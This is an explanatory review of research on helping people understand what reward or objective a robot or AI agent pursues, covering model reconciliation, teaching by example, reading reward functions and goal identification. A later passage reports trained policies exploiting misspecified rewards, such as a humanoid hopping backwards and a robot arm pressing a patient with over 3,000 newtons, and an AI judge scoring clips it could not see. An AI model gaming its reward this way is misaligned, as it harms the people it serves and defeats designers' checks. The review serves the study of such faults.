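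*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar exchange for cases where the person and the robot each have true but incomplete information. It proposes an experiment that would measure how accurate the two models become and how closely they agree. Agreement alone would not show accuracy, because a person and a robot could agree on the same mistake.

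### People who can't plan like a planner

A complete explanation makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's model, but the person may be unable to tell. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that their method assumes a perfectly rational listener, but note that people have found the explanations useful. They suggest simplifying the problem or showing examples of worse plans, but say that researchers are still far from an accurate model of how much planning a person can do.

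In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) tried to make the corrections easier to absorb by ordering them better. They argue that people revise the plan they expect after every new fact, so a badly ordered explanation makes them change their minds repeatedly. Their program used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a preferred order from explanations that people had given to others. This order depended heavily on how much each new fact would change the listener's best plan.

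In their test, people had to find the quickest safe way out of a damaged nuclear plant after hearing which places were dangerous:

| Order of the facts | People who found the correct plan |
|---|---|
| Learned from other people's explanations | 26 of 27 (96%) |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| By distance from the starting point | 8 of 12 (67%) |

This comes close to a prediction test, since people had to work out the best plan themselves. The gap between the learned order and a random one could easily be due to chance. People also rated their workload lower with the learned order, a difference reported as significant.

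The other study, *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019), spreads the corrections over the plan. When the robot is about to do something the person wouldn't expect, the program gives the corrections that explain it. One version makes sure that later corrections don't cast doubt on earlier actions. Another considers only the next action, on the assumption that a busy person won't reconsider earlier ones.

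The researchers recruited 150 people to supervise a simulated Mars rover while solving puzzles. They didn't tell participants that the rover had limited storage or had to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable. Two of the actions were random ones the researchers had added.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Actions that people questioned (average) |
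|---|---|---|
| Spread over the plan (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |
| Minimally complete, all at once | 80% | 7.3 |
| Minimally complete, split up at random | 75% | 8.8 |

Well-timed corrections therefore led to fewer false alarms, and splitting up the information at random led to more. But for an audit, noticing real faults is at least as important. The table can't show directly whether people still did so, because the researchers discarded responses that failed to identify the two random actions. They kept 94 of the 150 responses and dropped between 10 and 12 of the 30 in every group. Well-timed explanations apparently didn't make people miss more faults, but over a third of the participants seem to have missed at least one.

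Explanations during the plan also come too late for someone who has to approve it beforehand.

### When the question isn't whether the plan is optimal

Proving that a plan beats every alternative can take more corrections than the person needs. Suppose someone thinks corridor A is empty and doesn't know that a third corridor, C, is closed. In their model, C has no collisions and takes 6 minutes. A complete explanation has to correct both errors, because C would still seem better than B if only the first were corrected. If they only asked why the robot didn't take A, telling them about A's collisions is enough. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version of the search that compares the plan only with the foils a person names. The person may then ask about C, so the explanation can take several rounds.

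In other cases, the robot has no plan because the task is impossible. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) shows how to explain this to a person who thinks the task can be done. A hybrid system combines separate steps, such as moving from one cell of a warehouse to the next, with quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge.

In Sarwar's example, a robot has to carry a box across a warehouse. It starts with 10 units of charge and uses 2 in an ordinary cell, but 4 in a cell with an oil spill. The person doesn't know about the oil or about some of the obstacles. For each route that the person's map allows, the program does the following:

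1. It checks the route against the robot's map, ignoring the battery. If an obstacle blocks the route, it tells the person and updates their model.
2. If the route is clear, it checks whether the battery would last according to the person's own model. If not, the person has no reason to expect this route, and the program moves on without an explanation.
3. If the battery would last in the person's model, it repeats the calculation with the robot's. It then looks for a set of conditions that can't all hold together but could if any one of them were dropped.

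A route through six ordinary cells with no recharging needs 12 units, so the program discards it at the second step. Another route goes past a charging station and works in the person's model, but the oil drains the battery before the robot gets there. At the third step, the program identifies the oil as the cause.

The process ends when the person's model no longer contains a route that works. Explaining one failed route took 0.2 seconds on average, while dealing with all of them took about 23 minutes. Sarwar tested the method on the warehouse and on a system that monitors water levels, but not on people.

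## A simulated car that teaches its objective by example

Model reconciliation corrects people's beliefs about a robot one statement at a time, but a driving style is hard to break down into statements. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held et al., 2017) instead used examples of a simulated car's driving to show people its objective. A program chose a few traffic scenes, and people watched the car drive through them, then had to recognise how it would drive in new ones.

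The premise is that people can anticipate what a robot will do in unfamiliar situations if they understand its objective, even if they can't write down its reward function. A passenger who senses that the car's objective weights safety far above speed will expect it to brake and merge behind another car.

People eventually learn a car's objective by riding in it, but they learn little from most driving. On an empty motorway, an aggressive car and a cautious one both stay in their lane at the speed limit, and they behave differently only when another car is in the way.

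### Inverse reinforcement learning in reverse

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program usually infers a person's reward function, for example by estimating from someone's driving how much they care about keeping their distance. Huang and colleagues reverse the roles, so that a person infers the program's reward function from examples the program selects.

The car's reward is a weighted sum of five features:

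$$R_\theta = \theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2 + \dots + \theta_5\phi_5$$

The features $\phi$ measure closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. All five weights $\theta$ are negative, so the reward function penalizes each feature.

The program models the person as starting with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible set of weights. After the person has watched the car take paths $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, the model updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

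$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

Here $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ is the probability the person would assign to path $\xi_i$ if the car had weights $\theta$. The program greedily picks the scene that would most raise the probability of the true weights, updates the model, and repeats. It stops after ten scenes, or sooner if no further scene would help.

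### One merging scene and three possible cars

Suppose a person thinks the car is equally likely to be bold, moderate or cautious. In each case, it loses 1 point for each unit of effort, meaning changes of speed. For each unit of closeness to another car, it loses 1 point if it is bold, 3 if it is moderate and 6 if it is cautious. The car now has to merge into a lane where another car is driving:

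| Path | Closeness | Effort | Cost if bold | Cost if moderate | Cost if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead with a small gap | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 19 |
| Merge ahead with a larger gap | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Brake and merge behind | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The car is bold, so it merges ahead with a small gap. A person who makes exact inferences rules out any weights for which this path isn't the best. A moderate car would have left a larger gap and a cautious one would have merged behind, so this person knows the car is bold after one scene. If the other lane had been empty, closeness would have been zero on every path, so all three cars would have driven the same way and the person would have learned nothing about which one this was.

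Real people may not notice the size of the gap, or realise that a moderate car would have left a larger one. Huang and colleagues therefore modelled approximate learners, who compare the path they saw with the path the car would have taken under each possible set of weights. Some eliminate a set of weights if the difference, $d$, exceeds a threshold. Others keep every set but multiply its probability by $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly differences count.

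There are three ways of measuring the difference:

- By reward: how many points worse the observed path is than the possible car's own best path, according to that car's weights. This is 1 for the moderate car and 9 for the cautious one.
- By path: the average physical distance between the two paths. Suppose this is 5 metres for the moderate car and 20 for the cautious one.
- By strategy: zero if both paths follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead, and infinite if they don't.

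After the merging scene, these learners would believe different things:

| How the person learns | Bold | Moderate | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| By path, eliminating differences above 6 metres | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| By path, reducing probability ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| By reward, reducing probability ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| By strategy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

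The approximate learners need another scene to tell a bold car from a moderate one. The program might show the car behind a slower one, provided that a bold car would overtake and a moderate one would not.

### Testing the learner models on people

The experiment used a three-lane road with one other car, whose starting position and speed could vary, giving 21,216 possible scenes. In three kinds of scene, the simulated car could choose between two strategies. When merging, it could go ahead of the other car or behind it. When the other car was in front, it could follow or overtake. When the other car was tailgating, it could speed up or change lanes. In the remaining scenes, it could reach its goal without interacting with the other car.

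Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and discarded 30 who failed an attention check. Each person watched scenes chosen for one of six learner models, which were exact inference and five approximate versions. There are five approximate versions rather than six because elimination and reduced probability have the same effect when the difference is either zero or infinite. For exact inference, the program chose only one scene because that scene ruled out every wrong set of weights.

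The test had six new scenes, one for each strategy. Participants saw four possible paths in each, two for either strategy, and picked the one they thought best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was this rating, made negative if they were wrong.

Huang and colleagues report this score instead of the percentage of correct answers. Someone who was right half the time and always equally confident would average 0, while someone who guessed with a confidence of 4 would average −2. The group averages were all between −2.5 and 1.5, so even the best group probably made many mistakes.

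The best learner model compared paths and eliminated weights whose paths differed too much. People who saw the scenes chosen for this model scored significantly higher than those who saw the scene chosen for exact inference (p = .025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. But the researchers singled out this model after seeing the results for all five, and multiplying the p-value by five to allow for this gives .125.

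Huang and colleagues suggest that people compare paths by how they look rather than by how much reward they would earn. People also seem to notice differences within a strategy, since a car that merges with a tiny gap impresses them differently from one that leaves plenty of room.

In a follow-up, 28 people watched eight scenes picked at random, to imitate what a passenger might happen to see. The scenes chosen for the best learner model led to higher scores than the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = .23). The single scene chosen for exact inference seemed worse than random scenes.

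### Showing every strategy

The number of scenes people watched had almost no correlation with their scores (r = 0.03). Their scores depended instead on whether they had seen the strategy being tested. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car merge ahead but never behind tended to expect it always to merge ahead.

Huang and colleagues therefore changed the program to add examples of any missing strategies once further scenes would add little to the probability of the true weights. They tested this version on one new group and showed another group one random scene for each strategy. The two groups had 53 people in total.

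Scores were highest with the best learner model and full coverage of strategies, and significantly higher than with purely random scenes (p = .049). Random scenes with full coverage were not significantly better than purely random ones (p = .159). This suggests that both coverage and the learner model helped, but the evidence is weak. The researchers note that they did not correct the significant result for multiple comparisons. They also report a p-value of .07 for the overall effect of coverage, although the F statistic printed with it (1.82) corresponds to a p-value of about .18.

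The finding about missing strategies suggests a problem for audits. A manufacturer could show buyers only scenes in which its car gives way. Every scene would be genuine, but buyers might conclude that the car always gives way.

### Features that people have to know about

The learner models assume that people already know which features the car's reward contains and need to infer only their weights. Without this knowledge, an example can be confusing. Suppose someone watching the merging scene doesn't know that the car's reward penalises changes in speed. If only closeness counted, all three possible cars would merge behind, where closeness is zero. The car in the example merges ahead, so someone making exact inferences would have to reject all three.

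Huang (2019) studied this problem in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, using simulated learners that ignored either acceleration or turning. The chosen scenes taught them much less effectively. In half of these scenes, the car would have taken a different path if the ignored feature hadn't counted.

When simulated learners ignored acceleration, they learned best from the scenes for the path-and-elimination model, as people did in the experiment. Huang suggests that the participants may have overlooked acceleration too, because it is harder to notice in a video than from inside a car.

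Simulated learners learned as well as before when they considered an extra feature that was not in the car's reward function. But Huang counted them as successful if they learned the right trade-offs between the car's real features, whatever they believed about the extra one. A person who wrongly thought that the car was penalized for turning could meet this standard and still make bad predictions.

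The assumption is a serious limitation for an audit, because an unexpected feature in the reward is one of the things an auditor would most want to find. Huang also notes that the method applies only to policies that optimise an objective perfectly, since the trade-offs other policies make may vary from one situation to another.

### Inferring a reward or matching scenes

In principle, someone who had worked out the car's weights could predict when it would merge behind another car without having seen it do so, but the participants apparently couldn't do this reliably. The test also used the same three kinds of scene as the most informative examples, so people could often answer by remembering what the car had done in a similar scene. Teaching people with merging scenes and then testing them on tailgaters would have been more revealing.

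Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn some of the policy directly, or may first guess the car's strategy and then choose a path that fits it. In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) conclude that their original models don't fully capture how people generalise from examples, and propose a stronger model.

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues compared reward inference with matching, in which people expect an agent to do what it did in the most similar situation they remember. They gave each of 147 people one of two tasks. In one, an agent moved around a grid whose coloured tiles were worth between −100 and 100 points. In the other, an agent treated simulated HIV patients with two drugs, based on six blood-test levels.

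Participants saw examples chosen either for people who infer rewards or for people who match. They then predicted nine more actions and described how they had done it:

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described matching | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring a reward | One person | 27% |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for matching | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with examples chosen for reward inference | 33% | 37% |
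| Accuracy expected from guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, most people matched, and examples chosen for matching led to significantly better predictions (p < .001). Lage and colleagues had expected reward inference to be difficult in this task because people would struggle to work out how the drugs change the blood levels. As with the delivery robot, knowing the reward isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

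On the grid, the choice of examples made no significant difference. Most people's descriptions of how they reasoned were too vague to classify, but the 20 people who described inferring a reward predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for the 11 who described matching (p < .001). This doesn't prove that inferring the reward caused the better predictions, because people who found the task easier may also have been more likely to notice what the agent was rewarded for.

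Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, found a similar pattern with 39 people who learned about two robots on small grids. During the lessons, 25 of them had to explain their answers in writing. Fifteen of those 25 mostly wrote about the costs and benefits of features, such as whether a detour to a green tile was "worth it", and only two mostly referred to earlier examples. The fifteen generally predicted the robots' paths better than the other groups of explainers, but none of those groups had more than four people. Asking people to explain their answers, or to correct a wrong path, made no significant difference to their predictions.

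### How precisely people learn the weights

Knowing that a robot avoids mud is easier than knowing how long a detour it will take to do so. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested 216 people on both kinds of knowledge. They told participants which features mattered but not how much each one mattered.

One of Lee and colleagues' robots delivers packages, losing 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud. If it takes two extra steps to avoid a patch, a person can infer that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points. Someone who has seen only this might expect the robot to take four extra steps to avoid mud, too. Seeing it cross the mud instead would surprise them and let them infer that the penalty is at most 4 points. Lee and colleagues wrote a program that chooses examples by looking for paths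 that differ from what the person probably expects.

Participants then produced the robot's whole path in new layouts. The researchers rated a test as easy if most weights with the right signs would lead to the correct path, and as hard if few would. People got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. Many had apparently learned what the robot liked and disliked, but not the trade-offs precisely enough to predict close decisions. Some may have known the trade-offs but made mistakes in planning the path.

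Compared with the team's earlier way of choosing examples, surprising examples raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%. The surprising examples also took more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few differed too much from what people expected. In their earlier study, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), people had done better with simple examples that made patterns easy to spot.

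A teacher can also check what a person has learned before choosing the next example. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) tested people during the lessons and used their answers to update the teacher's model of their beliefs. This reduced the regret in people's predictions by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward a predicted path loses compared with the best path, so small mistakes count for less than large ones.

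*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also chooses examples by estimating what people will believe about the reward. This method may choose the wrong examples for tasks like HIV treatment, where most people matched cases instead of inferring a reward.

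## Can people read and check a reward function directly?

People who learn a reward function from examples often get its weights only roughly right. If the designer has written the function down, showing it to them seems simpler. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed an experiment to compare this approach with other ways of explaining a reward. They had in mind robots that learn what a person wants, since someone who can see what the robot has misunderstood can correct it sooner.

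The proposal covered six formats, four measures of understanding and four ways a task can be complex. One format gives people the reward's features and weights directly. Another uses abstractions, which group related features. For the delivery robot, an abstraction might replace separate penalties for hitting chairs, boxes and doors with a single penalty for hitting obstacles.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) reports that as the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and found the task more demanding. Giving them the reward directly worked well however many features there were, but full or nearly full information also meant a higher workload. Abstractions were the most effective of the other formats, and when there were many features, they were associated with a lower workload and better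 ratings.

*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) describes further experiments that varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many robots shared the work. People gave better ratings to scenarios with more robots. Sanneman suggests that a larger number of robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few robots with complicated ones.

### Two measures of understanding a reward

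Sanneman's analysis found that the four measures captured two things, feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how closely a person's idea of the features and weights matches the real ones. Policy alignment is how closely the behaviour the person would derive from the reward matches the best behaviour. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) used one measure of each.

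For feature alignment, people rank the features by importance. The program splits their ranking and the true one into pairwise comparisons, then divides the number of comparisons the two rankings share by the number that appear in either. Suppose the true ranking puts a collision first, then entering a private office, then a minute of travel. Someone who swaps the last two gets two of the three comparisons right. Together, the two rankings contain four different comparisons, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

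For policy alignment, people choose the path they think is best, $\xi^H$, and the program compares its reward with those of the best path, $\xi^*$, and the worst, $\xi^-$:

$$1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)}$$

If the best route costs 11.5, the worst costs 21.5 and the person picks one that costs 12.5, the score is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

Someone with a perfect ranking can still pick the wrong route, because the best route also depends on the sizes of the weights.

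### How much detail to show

Sanneman and colleagues then tested how the amount of detail affects understanding and workload. In one task, people had to find the most rewarding path across a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and 1. They saw a heat map that merged the squares into between one and eight regions, rather than the 25 individual values.

A map's complexity is how many bits of information a square's region gives about which square it is. The map's distortion is the mean squared error of the best guess at a square's value from its region. Suppose four squares are worth 0.9, 0.7, −0.5 and −0.7. Merging the two good squares and the two bad ones gives regions with averages of 0.8 and −0.6, so every guess is off by 0.1 and the distortion is 0.01. Merging the first square with the third and the second with the fourth gives averages of 0.2 and 0, so every guess is off by 0.7 and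 the distortion is 0.49. The first map is much more useful, although both have a complexity of 1 bit.

The researchers used the information bottleneck method to find groupings with low distortion for their complexity. They also made deliberately poor maps, for example by grouping squares by column, to vary distortion separately. A second task used the same approach with coloured samples, whose value depended on how much blue they contained. After exclusions, 45 people did each task.

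| Task | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, values change gradually | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, values change gradually | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, values change in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

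These are correlations, so −0.97 means people ranked the features much better when the map had less distortion. When the researchers pooled the two versions of each task, the link between complexity and workload was significant for both tasks.

The strongest correlations are partly a result of the study's design, since nobody can tell which squares are better from a map with only one region. The weaker results for paths are more interesting, and Sanneman and colleagues attribute them to the extra work of turning a reward into a plan. On the grid, the heat map covered the same squares that people had to cross. With the colours, people had to look up each sample on a separate chart before planning a path. Some of those with useless charts found the best path by guessing.

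### Choosing the better of two reward functions

People in these experiments had to understand a reward, but they were not asked whether it was the right one. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to make that judgement. Some of the time, the practitioners could also use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a new measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of behaviours.

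In the paper's example, a car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% risk of a crash is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points.

| Behaviour | Reward | Rank by reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Trip with a 10% risk of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The score compares the two rankings one pair at a time:

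$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. This example has six pairs and no ties. The rankings differ only on whether the risky trip is better than staying parked, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

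Raising the crash penalty to 100 makes the risky trip worth −1 and gives a score of 1. But a penalty of 100,000 also gives a score of 1, even though a car with that penalty would stay parked rather than take a 0.02% risk of a crash. The score can reveal a disagreement only about behaviours that someone has ranked, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking a varied set. In their test problem, scores based on 12 examples correlated highly with scores based on 1,200.

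They also prove that rescaling the rewards doesn't change the score, and neither does potential-based shaping, provided the behaviours in each pair start from the same distribution of states. A designer can therefore make these harmless changes without appearing to make the reward worse.

The test problem was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Practitioners saw 12 examples of behaviour, ranked by an expert, and had to choose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. The functions came mostly from an earlier study in which people had written their own. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that function did better at avoiding hunger. Everyone worked under all three conditions:

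| What practitioners saw | Correct choices | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The functions and their alignment scores | 93% | 1.96 |
| The functions, their scores and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

When they saw only the reward functions, six of the 11 practitioners did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, although all 11 had done research in reinforcement learning. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". But three practitioners made no mistakes, and they took less time with the functions alone than with the scores and plots.

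The improvement with scores is weak evidence of how well people can read a reward function. The "expert" ranking came from how long the agent avoided hunger, which is also how the researchers decided which choices were correct. Someone who always picked the function with the higher score would presumably have been right nearly every time without reading either one. The researchers acknowledge that the score can mislead if the ranking doesn't reflect what the person wants, but they didn't test whether practitioners would notice.

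A sample of 11 is too small to establish how common good readers are. Three perfect scores out of 11 are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 6% to 61% of practitioners, and each person made only a few choices, so some of those scores may have been luck. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that expertise guarantees a reliable reading, even when the agent's world has only 16 squares.

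### Setting eight weights by hand

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder job of setting the eight weights of Lunar Lander's reward function themselves. Again there were 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate. They watched 15 pairs of clips, knowing which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. Everyone could see the total reward their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the alignment score.

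The researchers then trained agents on each designer's final reward function. Agents put at least one leg on the landing pad in an average of 63% of flights if the designer had seen the score, and 20% if not (one-sided p = .042). A two-sided test would give about .08. Designers who saw the score also reported a workload about 30% lower.

The 20% average comes from five people and has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so one person's agents must have nearly always reached the pad while the other four people's almost never did. All five could check, pair by pair, whether their weights matched the expert's choice, and they changed the weights about 50 times on average. It isn't clear how many of them ended with weights that still didn't match the expert's choices, and how many had weights that matched but produced agents that failed to reach the pad.

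The researchers assumed that the eight features were enough to describe a good landing, so practitioners had to find the right weights but did not have to notice whether a feature was missing.

### An agent that explains the reward it has learned

An agent that infers its reward from data may have no readable list of weights. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents a way for a tester to check such a reward by asking the agent to explain it.

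Their main example is a self-driving car whose training data includes a pedestrian crossing the road with two dogs. The driver stopped. At least four rewards fit this scene, and they lead to different behaviour elsewhere:

| The car gets a reward for stopping for | Pedestrian with dogs | Pedestrian alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Stops | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
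| Pedestrians with dogs | Stops | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians or dogs (intended) | Stops | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Any object | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The method works as a loop:

1. The program uses ranked examples of behaviour to estimate how probable each candidate reward is.
2. The tester picks a situation from the training data. The program shows how much reward the most probable candidate gives there, and how much each feature contributes.
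3. The tester approves or rejects this explanation.
4. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct contributions or sees an explanation from another candidate and picks the better of the two.
5. The program uses this feedback to update the probabilities. It repeats the process until the most probable reward passes every test.

In the example, the explanation might give little weight to dogs themselves. A tester who notices this can reject the explanation without seeing the car meet a lone dog. This is an advantage over watching the car, because the car behaves correctly in every scene in the data.

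How much the tester learns depends on the form of the explanation. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the explanation is its gradient (how steeply the reward rises or falls with each feature), the explanation lists the weights. A tester who can supply the correct explanation has therefore written down the whole reward. Choosing between two explanations is easier but gives less information. If the explanations are random, each choice rules out half the remaining candidates on average, so seven choices rule out about 99%.

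Saliency maps are weaker because they show the size of each contribution but not its direction. A tester may approve a map that correctly marks dogs as important even if the car's reward function gives them the wrong sign. With five features, up to 32 different rewards could produce the same map.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on five small simulated problems. In three of them, agents trained on the learned rewards received these average penalties (lower is better):

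| Problem | Ranked examples only | With choices between gradients | With choices between saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping for pedestrians and dogs | 4.19 | 2.01 | 15.6 | 2.00 |
| Avoiding lava that never appears in the data | 7.72 | 2.50 | 5.50 | 2.50 |
| Planning a safe and comfortable route | 6.20 | 4.41 | 4.51 | 3.58 |

Gradient explanations made the learned rewards much better. In the first problem, saliency maps left the car far worse off than if nobody had checked its reward. Adding examples from the same source stopped helping after 128 examples for the simpler rewards and 1,024 for the others.

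The feedback in these experiments came from a simulated tester, an "oracle" that knew the intended reward, and the researchers report no human participants. The results therefore show how useful correct answers are, but not whether people can give them. The experiments used 64 choices between explanations for the simpler rewards and 256 for the others. A person making 256 such choices would probably get tired and make mistakes, and a mistaken choice could rule out the right reward.

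### What reading can miss

People can find some errors by reading the reward function, sometimes with a little arithmetic. With 10 points for a safe trip and −50 for a crash, driving has a higher expected reward than parking whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. That threshold is alarmingly high, and a reader can find it without training the car. Readers can also notice a missing feature, such as dogs, or a reward with the wrong sign. But as with Lunar Lander's shaping rewards, the code may not show how much a reward affects the agent's decisions.

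Other errors depend on which behaviours are possible and what each would earn. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example from HumanoidBench, a 2024 set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot. The designers had written rewards for tasks such as walking and crawling. Of 67 policies trained on these tasks using AI-written rewards, nine earned more than 75% of the designers' reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural.

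Training sometimes produces strange behaviour for reasons unrelated to the reward. To rule this out, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earn about as much as the trained policies, so the designers' rewards don't distinguish these behaviours from walking or crawling. To find this fault by reading the reward functions, someone would have had to think of hopping backwards and work out its score.

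Whether a reward function works also depends on how the agent learns. In *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, Booth (2024) found that experts write reward functions with a particular learning algorithm in mind, instead of describing the task independently of the algorithm. A reward function that works with one algorithm may fail with another, even if nothing in the function looks wrong.

Language models now write reward functions too. A typical system has a model write several candidates, trains a policy on each, and asks the model to revise the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one run in which a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the initial checks, but the success rates of the policies trained on them ranged from 0% to 89%.

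Training a policy and watching it would have exposed the hopping robot, but some faults don't show up on video either. In another simulated task, a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One trained policy scored well on the designers' main reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers compared the benchmarks' own scores with people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task. The correlation was 0.78 for a robot arm handling objects, but only 0.36 for robots assisting patients and 0.26 for the humanoid. These figures are rough because only two people, both co-authors, did the rating.

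AI judges have the same difficulty. In this study, a model was confident enough to score clips in which the camera angle hid the result, which the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves. They recommend giving such judges measurements as well as video, such as the robot's speed when the task is to move fast. The scratching task did include a separate score for patients' preferences, and the policy that pressed too hard did badly on it.

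## Can people tell which goal an agent was trained on?

People who use a trained agent may have no reward function to read, or may doubt that the agent pursues the one they have read. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of an agent's decisions let people work out its reward. Most earlier tests, like the one with reward bars, had asked people to predict the agent's next action. Towers and colleagues object to this because training maximises the total reward over a whole episode. They instead asked 100 people to name the agent's goal.

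### Four agents in one game

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents, each with its own reward:

- Eat dots: 1 point for each dot.
- Hunt: 1 point for each energy pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive: 0.5 points for each step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 points for each step alive.

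They included the last goal to find out whether people could recognise behaviour that no sensible player would choose.

For each question, participants saw a still image of the game and one explanation, picked one of the four goals, and rated their confidence. They answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- A video of a similar situation. The program searches recordings of the agent's play for a moment like the current one and shows what the agent did next.
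- A reward forecast. A chart shows the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps, and the language model GPT-4o summarises it in a sentence.
- A sentence naming the agent's next action.
- A saliency map for the agent's next action.

Each of the 20 images appeared with all four agents, so the image alone gave no clue to the goal, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right |
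|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 5 |

Only the videos helped people do better than guessing on all four goals, though they contain no information about the reward. People inferred the goal from what the agent did, and they mostly confused goals that overlap. Of about 100 answers about the agent that ate dots, 46 said its goal was hunting and 41 said it was eating dots. An agent that clears the maze of dots will eat energy pills on the way, so a short clip can fit either reward.

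### Forecasting the reward at each step

A Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't show when the agent expects its rewards. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone with two paths. On one path, the drone collects a coin worth 1 point on each of four steps, and on the other it collects nothing until the last step, when it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the treasure.

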